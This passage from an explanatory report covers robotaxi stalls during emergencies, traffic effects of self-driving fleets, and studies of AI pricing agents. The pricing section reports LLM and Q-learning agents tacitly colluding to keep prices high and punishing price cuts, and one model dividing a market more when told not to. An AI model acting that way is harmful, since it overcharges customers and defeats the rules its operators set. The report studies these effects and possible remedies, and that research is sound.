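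A simple calculation shows how a cautious rule can have this effect even when each car acts reasonably. Suppose 1,000 cars share a team of remote helpers who can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours, so the team gets 500 requests an hour and keeps up. In a power cut, each moving car needs help every 20 minutes, or three times an hour. The team can then keep only 400 cars moving, since $400 \times 3 = 1{,}200$. The other 600 are stopped around the city, and each waits half an hour for an answer.

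Human drivers also freeze at dark signals, but they don't all do it together. Suppose a confusing scene makes 1 human driver in 100 stop dead. Among 1,000 drivers, about 10 stop in scattered places, and traffic goes around them. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same software, and 1 kind of scene in 100 makes it stop. If a city-wide event puts every car in the same kind of scene, the average is still 10 stopped cars per event, but no cars stop in 99 events and all 1,000 stop in the hundredth. Emergency crews can plan around a few scattered stopped cars much more easily than around a rare event that stops every car at once.

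Smaller versions of this can happen without a power cut. Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck for 50 minutes behind a cluster of other Waymos.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company that finds a good fix can give it to every car at once, whereas each human driver has to learn about traffic breaks separately. But the company has to find the fix first, as the repeated closed-lane recalls show.

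### Fines and permits

California has introduced two sets of rules in response to such incidents. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to give a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also order a company to clear an area, and it must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. But critics say the law behind the notices doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives one, the trucking magazine Land Line reported.

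A second law, SB 1246, introduces fines. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. A company is liable if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Violating the law isn't a crime. The city or county has to sue, and it keeps the money if it wins, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

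Thirty minutes is a long time in an emergency. This fine might not have applied to the car at the grass fire, and it certainly would not apply to a car that held up an ambulance for five minutes. Neither November freeway incident would have triggered it.

Other parts of the law may do more good. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote-help sessions they expect to run at once, and enough staff to respond immediately. These requirements directly address the bottleneck in the power cut. If its whole fleet fails, a company must also tell local dispatchers where its cars are. The law also adds traffic-control and parking-enforcement staff to the officials who can call on a company for help, which settles in writing a small part of the question of who has authority.

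The DMV's control over permits has had the most visible effect so far. After an order that covered only California, Waymo stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A $10,000 fine is unlikely to have the same effect on a company of Waymo's size.

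### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Published comparisons strongly suggest that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, despite these difficulties. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash record of the company's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Waymo's later updates show similar results.

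Waymo was involved in both studies, and the result depends partly on which human drivers are used for comparison. But US companies have to report driverless crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the crash data. The differences are also large enough that a somewhat different benchmark probably wouldn't eliminate them.

Kusano and colleagues' figures cover ordinary streets, and Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025, so the figures don't measure safety on the roads where the DMV intervened. The study also covers too few miles to compare death rates. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance in the study.

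The figures also describe the cars together with their remote helpers. US Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate those helpers and called the industry "deeply opaque" about how much it relies on them. Waymo's results also don't apply to other companies. Tesla's published safety figures are for a different product, cars that a human driver supervises. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised those figures for "serious statistical problems".

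The most important gap here is that a crash rate counts only crashes. The car on Interstate 280 and the three on Highway 101 hit nothing, and a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes can have a perfect crash record. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers by this measure and still be worse at getting out of the way. Measuring that takes data on stalled cars, blocked roads and response times, which SB 1246 will require companies to send to the DMV every quarter.

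## Do self-driving cars make traffic better or worse for everyone else?

Self-driving cars affect other drivers even in ordinary traffic, through the roads they fill, how they change lanes and how much distance they keep. Whether they help or harm other drivers depends partly on whose journeys they are designed to shorten. Most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation, though a few experiments have measured real traffic.

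### Two roads to town

Suppose 1,000 drivers go from a suburb to a city every morning by one of two roads. Road A is long but never crowded, and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is short but narrow. It takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if they all do.

If every driver wants the quickest trip, they all end up on B, because B takes less than 60 minutes as long as anyone is still on A. Everyone then spends 60 minutes, as they would without B. This is a *Wardrop equilibrium*, in which every route in use takes the same time and no unused route is quicker. It is the Nash equilibrium for traffic with so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects travel times.

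The best split is half and half. Drivers on A still take 60 minutes, but those on B take 30, and the mean falls to 45.

Now suppose that a quarter of the cars are self-driving and choose routes to reduce everyone's total travel time. The other 750 drivers are on B. One more car on B would spend 45 minutes there and add 3.6 seconds to each of the other 750 trips, or another 45 minutes in all. A self-driving car would therefore add 90 minutes to the total by taking B but only 60 by taking A, so it takes A. The mean travel time falls to 48.75 minutes, but the self-driving cars' riders spend 60 minutes and everyone else spends 45.

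The riders still spend 60 minutes, so they are no worse off, but they get none of the benefit. Any one of them could save 15 minutes by switching to B. A rival company could offer its customers that switch, but if all the riders accepted, everybody would be back to 60 minutes.

A company that cares about all of its own riders, but no one else, would do something in between. It would send half of its fleet down each road so that its cars don't crowd each other.

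| What the self-driving quarter does | Their riders' mean | Everyone else | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car takes its own quickest road | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The fleet minimises its own riders' mean | 56.25 | 52.5 | 53.44 |
| The fleet minimises everyone's total | 60 | 45 | 48.75 |

If the fleet's riders took turns on the slow road, each of them would gain. Other drivers would gain twice as much, even though the company does not consider them. But the average travel time across all drivers would still be well above what full altruism would achieve.

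### When altruistic routing helps, harms or changes nothing

Altruistic cars can only help in the two-road example, but that isn't true of every network. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, work out conditions for each outcome. In their model, a human driver judges a road by its travel time $t(f)$, where $f$ is the amount of traffic on it. An altruistic car judges it by

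$$t(f) + f\,t'(f),$$

where the second term is the delay that one more car causes for everybody else on the road.

Altruistic cars can't increase total travel time if no route ends up with more human drivers than before. In that case, they have replaced human drivers without pushing any onto other routes. This always holds when drivers choose between parallel roads, such as A and B, or between several sets of parallel roads in a row.

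Self-driving cars don't change the traffic on any road if all routes take the same time when empty. In that case, under the standard travel-time formula that Yi and Wei use, they rank the routes in the same order as human-driven cars do.

A few altruistic cars can make traffic worse by moving to a route that nobody was using. Their own trips take longer, while drivers on the route they left save time. If those drivers save less time than the altruistic cars lose, total travel time rises.

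One of Yi and Wei's examples shows how a car that tries to reduce total travel time can increase it. Drivers have several routes through a small network, plus a direct road that nobody uses. If the time units are minutes, the usual routes take 13.89 minutes and the direct road takes 18.3, so an altruistic car that switches to the direct road loses 4.41 minutes. It switches because it would save other drivers 4.89 minutes in total if nobody else changed route. But the human drivers do change routes, and some move to one that crosses a connecting road, where each car delays others the most. The saving shrinks to 4.38 minutes, slightly less than the altruistic car's loss.

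In this example, total travel time keeps rising until about 5 per cent of cars are altruistic. The increase is less than 0.1 per cent, so it is hardly a reason to avoid altruistic cars. But it shows that they can increase total travel time if they don't account for other drivers moving in response.

Yi and Wei also prove that a whole fleet under one central controller reaches the same equilibrium if each extra car slows a road at least as much as the one before. But their controller takes the human drivers' routes as given. A controller that predicted how those drivers would react could keep its cars off the direct road.

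### Fleets that learn their routes

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated self-driving cars that have to learn the effect of each choice, whereas the cars in the previous results start with that information. They used the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with 1,200 drivers who each chose among three routes every day. After 1,000 simulated days, they replaced 377 of the drivers with self-driving cars, which trained for 3,000 days while the human drivers kept to their habits. Both groups then adapted to each other for another 2,000 days.

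The researchers repeated this with six different rewards for the cars. The table shows the change in travel time compared with all-human traffic. Negative numbers mean quicker trips.

| What each self-driving car tries to do | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and the fleet's | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
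| Shorten its own trip and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

In the first four rows, the self-driving cars crowd onto the best routes and some human drivers give up the ones they preferred. Human drivers lose less than half a second per minute of travel on average, although this varies a lot between parts of the town. The cars also had better information, because they saw which routes earlier cars had chosen that day while the human drivers relied on experience. With only three runs per reward, we can conclude little from the small differences among these four rows.

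The altruistic fleet was meant to shorten everyone's trips, but it could have shortened them more by copying the selfish fleet. The problem seems to lie more in the training than in the altruism, and Akman and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the behaviour was hard to learn. Each altruistic car's reward was the average travel time of all traffic within five minutes of its own departure. One car's route barely changes that average, so the reward gives little information about whether the car chose a good route. A selfish car gets a much clearer signal from its own trip.

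The hostile fleet did the most harm to human drivers, but it harmed its own riders far more. Its cars often chose the longest route, which has priority at a few junctions, and Akman and colleagues suggest that this priority let the cars hold up queues of human drivers. A company with paying passengers has little reason to run its fleet this way.

### Self-interested lane changes

Self-driving cars that change lanes to increase their own speed can also help other drivers. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained self-driving cars to decide when to change lanes on a simulated three-lane ring road. Each car's reward was its own speed, minus a penalty for each lane change. The trained cars raised the maximum flow of traffic compared with the same cars using a standard lane-changing program.

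This happens because the cars sort themselves into groups. Chen and colleagues assumed that a self-driving car follows another self-driving car at 1 second and a human driver at 1.25 seconds, while human drivers always keep 1.5 seconds. If equal numbers of the two kinds alternate, the average gap is 1.375 seconds. If each kind follows its own kind, the average falls to 1.25 seconds, which leaves room for about 10 per cent more cars. The researchers fitted a bargaining model to the simulation and estimated that human drivers got 65 per cent of the freed road space.

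The benefit depends on those assumed gaps. A cautious self-driving car that kept a 2-second gap from every vehicle would take up more road than the human driver it replaced. The claim that nobody loses holds across all 12 combinations of traffic density and self-driving share only if a group that is up to 4 per cent slower than before still counts as no worse off. Human drivers were at most 1 per cent slower, so any larger loss fell on the self-driving cars.

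Real lane changes give some idea of how often drivers' interests conflict. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, analysed 7,636 lane changes that Waymo's cars had recorded in several US cities. They sorted the behaviour of the vehicle changing lanes, and of the one behind it in the new lane, into two clusters each. They labelled gentle lane changes and slowing down to make room as cooperative, and the rest as defecting.

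Waymo's cars were somewhat more cooperative than human drivers. They changed lanes gently 69 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for human drivers, and made room 33 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent. By the study's counts, human drivers made room for a Waymo car in 32 per cent of cases and for another human driver in 25 per cent. They showed no sign of the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in laboratory games, though Waymo's cars may have picked easier moments to move over.

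Chung and colleagues looked for social dilemmas by estimating what each vehicle would gain from every combination of choices, given the speeds and gaps just before the lane change. The vehicle changing lanes faced a social dilemma in about 4 per cent of cases, the vehicle behind in about 11 per cent, and both at once in only 33 of the 7,636 cases. Most of the dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas or *stag hunts*, in which cooperating is a vehicle's best choice if the other also cooperates but leaves it worse off if the other does not. The game of chicken, which resembles the merge game, was rare.

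These percentages are less certain than the lane changes they are based on, because the payoffs are estimates from a model that predicts individual outcomes only moderately well. Chung and colleagues also warn that the dataset has inaccuracies, and they present the study mainly as a demonstration of their method. The data include only completed lane changes, so they miss drivers who wanted to move over and gave up, which could be one reason chicken appears so rarely. The study also found that cooperation spreads as vehicles meet repeatedly, but this result comes from a simulation.

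### How one steady car damps stop-and-go waves

Traffic jams can form without an accident or a narrowing of the road. In dense traffic, one driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and cars further back stop. Cars at the front of the jam then pull away while others join at the rear, so the jam moves backwards as a wave.

One car can interrupt this by driving at the average speed. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds at 5. A follower who copies it passes the wave on, but one who drives at a steady 7.5 metres per second covers the same 300 metres in the same 40 seconds. The gap ahead grows by 50 metres and then shrinks by 50 metres, and the drivers behind follow a car that never brakes. Unlike taking the slow road, this adds almost no time to the riders' trip. But it needs a large gap, and on a road with several lanes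 other drivers may move into it.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with real cars. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around and told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared within three minutes in every run. The researchers then had one car drive steadily, using a different method in each of three experiments. The table compares traffic during the waves with the best period under each method.

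| Who controlled the steady car's speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed from an observer | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| A trained human driver, with a target speed from an observer | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Software that estimated the target speed itself | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The trained driver's success shows that steady driving matters, whether a person or a machine does it. The target speed matters too. In the first experiment, a target of 7.5 metres per second removed the wave almost completely, but at 8 the car was faster than the traffic, had to brake, and started a new wave. Smoother traffic isn't always faster, since the only method that needed no outside help slightly reduced the number of cars getting through.

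These are field measurements, but the ring is a favourable place to make them. It has one lane, so nobody can cut in, and every driver is at most 260 metres behind the steady car.

In November 2022, a group of universities ran 100 cars with specially adapted cruise control in ordinary traffic for five days on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. These cars made up more than 2 per cent of the traffic around them, according to the US Energy Department's record of the project, *CIRCLES*. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can have negative effects, according to the same record, so automation by itself doesn't smooth traffic.

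Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, later examined one of the 100 cars as it met a single wave in rush-hour traffic. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle nearby. The variance in speed was 52 per cent lower over the 400 metres behind the car than ahead of it, so the typical variation was about 31 per cent lower. The wave continued in a lane without a controlled car.

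Speeds began to oscillate again about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it their variance was 5 per cent higher than ahead of it. One steady car can therefore smooth traffic only over a short stretch of one lane. If a lane holds 50 cars per kilometre, a steady car every 600 metres would mean about 1 car in 30. That is a small share, but the steady cars would have to be spread evenly across all lanes, and another car cutting in closely could make this controller switch itself off.

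This evidence comes from one car and one wave, and it measures how smoothly people drove rather than their travel times. The possible time savings seem modest. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) used a traffic model to estimate how much congestion the best possible speed limits could have removed from a 5.6-kilometre stretch of the same motorway. The estimates for eight congested days ranged from 17 to 89 per cent, or between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle. Those limits would apply to every driver, so a few steady cars would probably save less.

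## Will AI agents that set prices keep them too high?

When rival shops stop undercutting each other, they gain at their customers' expense. Shops that agree on a price form a cartel, which is illegal. They may also keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, which economists call *tacit collusion*. Software tracks rivals' prices constantly and reacts immediately, so it may be better than people at keeping prices high this way.

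### How high prices hold without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell the same product. If both charge a high price, each earns 5 per period. A shop that undercuts takes all the customers and earns 10 that period, but its rival then drops its price to cost, and neither shop earns anything afterwards. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, keeping the price high is worth $5/(1-\gamma)$ and undercutting is worth 10, so keeping it high is at least as profitable if $\gamma$ is at least one half.

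Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{comp}}},$$

where the three profits are those from undercutting, from sharing the high price and from competing. Here that is $(10-5)/(10-0)$. If the rival notices a cut only a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 0.8. It also rises to 0.8 if five shops share the 10, because each then gives up only 2 per period by cutting.

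A shop that changes prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so impatience rarely stops it from keeping prices high. Reaching the high price without discussing it is harder. A program can do this through reinforcement learning, and the simplest example is *Q-learning*. The program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both shops charged last time. After each period, it moves the estimate for the price it just charged part of the way towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the resulting situation.

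Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, each estimate moves 15 per cent of the way toward new evidence, and after a period of high prices the program's estimates for holding and cutting its price are both 30. It holds, earns 5 and remains in a situation with an estimated value of 30. The new evidence is $5 + 0.9 \times 30 = 32$, so the estimate for holding rises to 30.3. Another time it cuts and earns 10, but this starts a price war, a situation with an estimated value of 5. The evidence is $10 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.5$, so the estimate for cutting falls to 27.7. From then on the program favours holding, which has the higher estimate. Nobody programmed it to collude; low profits followed the cut because the rival's program had learned, in the same way, to respond to a low price with a low price.

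In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulation that pairs of sellers using Q-learning kept prices above the competitive level. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period. Their products differed slightly, so a small price cut won some of the rival's customers but not all. With a cost of 1 per item, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single period) was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both shops would have charged about 1.92. In the main setting, the two sellers made 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn compared with competing sellers. This share fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. When the researchers forced one of two sellers to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then rose back over several periods.

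These sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle. At one price a day, that is more than 2,000 years, so a real shop would have to train its program in a simulation first and hope the simulation resembled its market.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted (by 28 per cent, according to a 2020 version of the study). The rise began about a year after the second station adopted, which would fit programs that take time to learn. The researchers couldn't confirm which stations used the software or inspect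 it, so they can't rule out other explanations, but the pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations to track their costs.

### Pricing agents built on language models

A language model doesn't need 850,000 periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two shops its own LLM agent and told each agent in ordinary words to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. They didn't know how demand worked or that the rival was a program, and they could communicate only through prices.

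The researchers ran the main experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, for 300 periods per run. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. One reminded the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units, and prices were lower. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without intending collusion. The original experiment used GPT-4, and the August 2026 version of the study reports that the results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

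Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause of the high prices. They rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's notes with notes that advised against starting a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so trying to avoid price wars is at least part of the reason agents keep prices high.

How high prices go depends a lot on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again led to higher prices than the second, but only about 5 per cent of runs under the first version went above the monopoly price, and the average price under the second was slightly below the competitive one. Keppo and colleagues used a smaller DeepSeek model, and their agents' prices settled at 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price of 1.47, after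 about 195 periods. When they told both agents to consider only the current period's profit, the price settled at the competitive level. The theory of tacit collusion predicts this, because an agent that disregards future profit has no reason to avoid a price war.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

In the two-shop example, the threat of a price war keeps the price high. High prices alone don't show that such a threat exists, because the agents might just charge a lot out of habit. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for the threat directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next price with what the same rival charged in the original.

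Q-learning sellers passed this test. When one seller cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller lost money overall. Of nine LLM agents working from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, and what an agent learned depended on its training partner:

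- An agent that trained with copies of itself learned to add a fixed markup to its cost, and ignored its rival.
- An agent that trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep its price high, because every cut came straight back at it. Two copies of this agent earned 1.5 times the competitive profit together, but neither reacted to a cut, so either could have gained by undercutting.
- An agent that trained against a rival that kept undercutting learned to match the cuts. Two copies earned almost the same profits as the tit-for-tat pair, and in four of nine training runs their matching made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable.

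Nobody could tell the second pair from the third by their prices. None of these agents learned to start a price war unaided, though a war would have earned them more than matching. This is because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what an agent tries, and the agents that faced the undercutting rival tried a war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances. When the researchers forced a war in one out of ten answers during training, the agents did learn it, but most used it only in situations like those where it had been forced.

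These results weaken part of Fish and colleagues' case. One of their arguments is that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if agents rewarded high prices and punished low ones. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to consider only current profit, which has no reason to punish its rival. The experiment with replaced notes is stronger evidence, although it shows only that agents avoid price wars, not that they would fight one. The two studies also disagree about how reliably GPT-5.2 reaches high prices. This may be partly because Tran and Yu ran their sessions for at most 150 periods instead of 300, and prices in two of the eight sessions were still falling at the end.

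An overcharge costs customers the same whether or not other sellers would punish a price cut, so Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at prices. The distinction matters more for predicting whether the high price will last. If nobody would punish a cut, a shop that tries lower prices will find them more profitable, and the high price should collapse.

### Are real markets too messy for this?

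Most of these experiments put two copies of the same model in a simplified market. Real sellers use different software, have different information and face new competitors, so it is reasonable to doubt that the results apply to real markets.

Keppo and colleagues found some support for the sceptic, since most of the differences they tested between sellers reduced the overcharge. Pairing a patient agent with one that cared only about current profit reduced it from 22 to 10 per cent. Hiding the rival's past prices from one of the two agents reduced it to 7 per cent, and pairing an LLM agent with a Q-learner reduced it to between 2 and 8 per cent. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's price. With GPT-5-mini, however, the overcharge for two patient agents fell only from 57 to 42 per cent when one of them couldn't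 see the other's prices.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as sellers are added, and that the overcharge is only 3 per cent with five sellers. But they compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table uses their average prices, with the competitive price recalculated for each number of sellers from the same demand formula.

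| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The five sellers never settled on a stable price. The 15 per cent figure is based on their lowest price in the final period, so it is, if anything, too low. Adding competitors does lower prices, but by less than the original figures suggest. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is what a monopolist would charge in this market, but it is also exactly twice the cost. The agents that Tran and Yu trained against scripted rivals also settled at twice the cost, so a tendency to choose round numbers may explain the price as well as any strategy does.

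*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixed markets more thoroughly. Four sellers used the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Each of the 11 combinations had 20 runs of 200 periods. The profit index in the table is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
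|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers had a low profit index because they charged so much that they drove customers away and earned less than they would have at lower prices. A regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for competition.

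Across all combinations, sellers' profits were not significantly lower in mixed markets than in uniform ones. Which models were present mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the uniform ones, and half of its runs still ended with profits well above the competitive level. The effects of particular pairings are uncertain because none remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

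These markets also give a reason to doubt that high prices collapse quickly when sellers don't punish undercutting. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85, and DeepSeek earned clearly more. Once the market had settled, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five, even though they were losing customers. DeepSeek had little reason to go lower, so customers kept paying far more than 1.33.

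Prices depend on how a shop sets up its agent as well as on which model it buys. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up pricing near cost in such a market. LLM agents that saw the full price history and set a price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and updated their pricing every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

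Random noise does less to prevent high prices than the sceptic might hope, since Fish and colleagues report that their results hold under noise and unequal demand. The effect of a new seller is harder to judge. When Garra added a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level, the two LLM agents' prices fell below the new competitive level in every run. But that seller could not learn to charge more. A real newcomer might buy the same kind of pricing agent as the existing sellers, and results from the four-seller markets suggest that it would often join them in keeping prices high.

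The German petrol stations are the best evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices outside a laboratory, because their market is real and noisy. But the rise depended on both competing stations adopting the algorithms. LLM pricing is too new for a comparable field study.

### Warnings, penalties and published rules

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents cut their prices from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it, close to cost. No shop would want that, because the agents no longer earned even a normal profit.

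Warnings worked less well in Garra, which compared telling the agents that someone was monitoring the market with a financial penalty and with the random entrant. The figures below are for the instructions that had led to higher prices. They use an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the instructions | 0.24 |
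| Penalty for overcharging | 0.08 |
| Random entrant | −0.37 |

The penalty grew with how much a seller had overcharged and for how long. The agents weren't given the penalty formula and only received lower profits when prices were high. The penalty worked well, but it depends on knowing the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the demand formula but a real regulator would have to estimate. Each figure comes from only seven runs.

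*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested published rules with automatic sanctions. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each taking one product. Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so the researchers counted only specialisation beyond the competitive level.

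Their system, a *governance graph*, is a public list of the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to another:

1. A program checks each round's output for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a product.
2. A firm that triggers the check first gets a warning.
3. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of that round's profit.
4. As a last resort, the system suspends the firm from the market for several rounds.
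5. A firm that returns to competitive behaviour earns credits that reduce its fines, and can get back to good standing.

The sanctions are meant to make collusion unprofitable even for agents that give no weight to the rules. This requires the chance of being sanctioned times the cost of the sanction to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra 5 per round and the system catches it a quarter of the time, the sanction has to cost at least 20.

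Severe market division occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs without rules, in 44 per cent when the instructions only prohibited it, and in 6 per cent with the governance graph. The improvement appeared in all three same-model pairs and all three mixed pairs. Without rules, mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs, which is closer to Lee's result than to that of Keppo and colleagues.

The prohibition failed most clearly with GPT-5 Mini, which divided the market slightly more when told not to, although it thoroughly followed a similar instruction in the pricing experiment. Dividing a market may be harder for a model to recognise as collusion than charging a high price, or the different wording may explain the result. Either way, a warning's success in one market is weak evidence that it will work in another.

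The governance graph issued 427 fines in 90 runs, so the agents kept breaking the rules despite the fines. The program that detects violations uses much the same measures of market division that the researchers used to judge success, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs. Total profits fell by only 16 per cent, and part of that fall may be the fines themselves, so it is unclear how much customers would gain.

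### What the law can reach

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company may legally watch a competitor's price and match it, even if both expect prices to stay high as a result. If two shops independently buy pricing agents and the agents learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement for a prosecutor to prove. Courts have been reluctant to treat high prices alone as an offence, partly because they would struggle to say what a company should have done instead, since it can't run its business well while ignoring its rivals' prices.

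As Fisher (2025) points out, "algorithmic collusion" refers to several different things, and the law treats them differently. The easiest cases for the law to address are those in which rivals share information through the same software. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, and alleged that the software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use rivals' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. The settlement includes no fine or admission of wrongdoing. More than two dozen landlords separately agreed to pay tenants over $141 million.

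Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on hidden prices as support for this approach. That support is indirect, because they hid prices that any shopper could see, while RealPage's data were private. The settlement's terms also wouldn't have affected the agents in any of these pricing experiments, because those agents needed only public prices.

Using the same pricing software isn't enough to prove an agreement. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The hotels had licensed it independently and didn't have to follow its recommendations. In 2024, a trial judge in New Jersey dismissed a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, partly because the plaintiffs didn't allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The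 Third Circuit appeals court's July 2026 ruling in the same case now takes precedence over that reasoning. Since January 2026, California law has made such cases easier to bring, but it still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

Prosecutors expect companies to understand their pricing tools. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company can fully understand its agent without having made an agreement with anyone.

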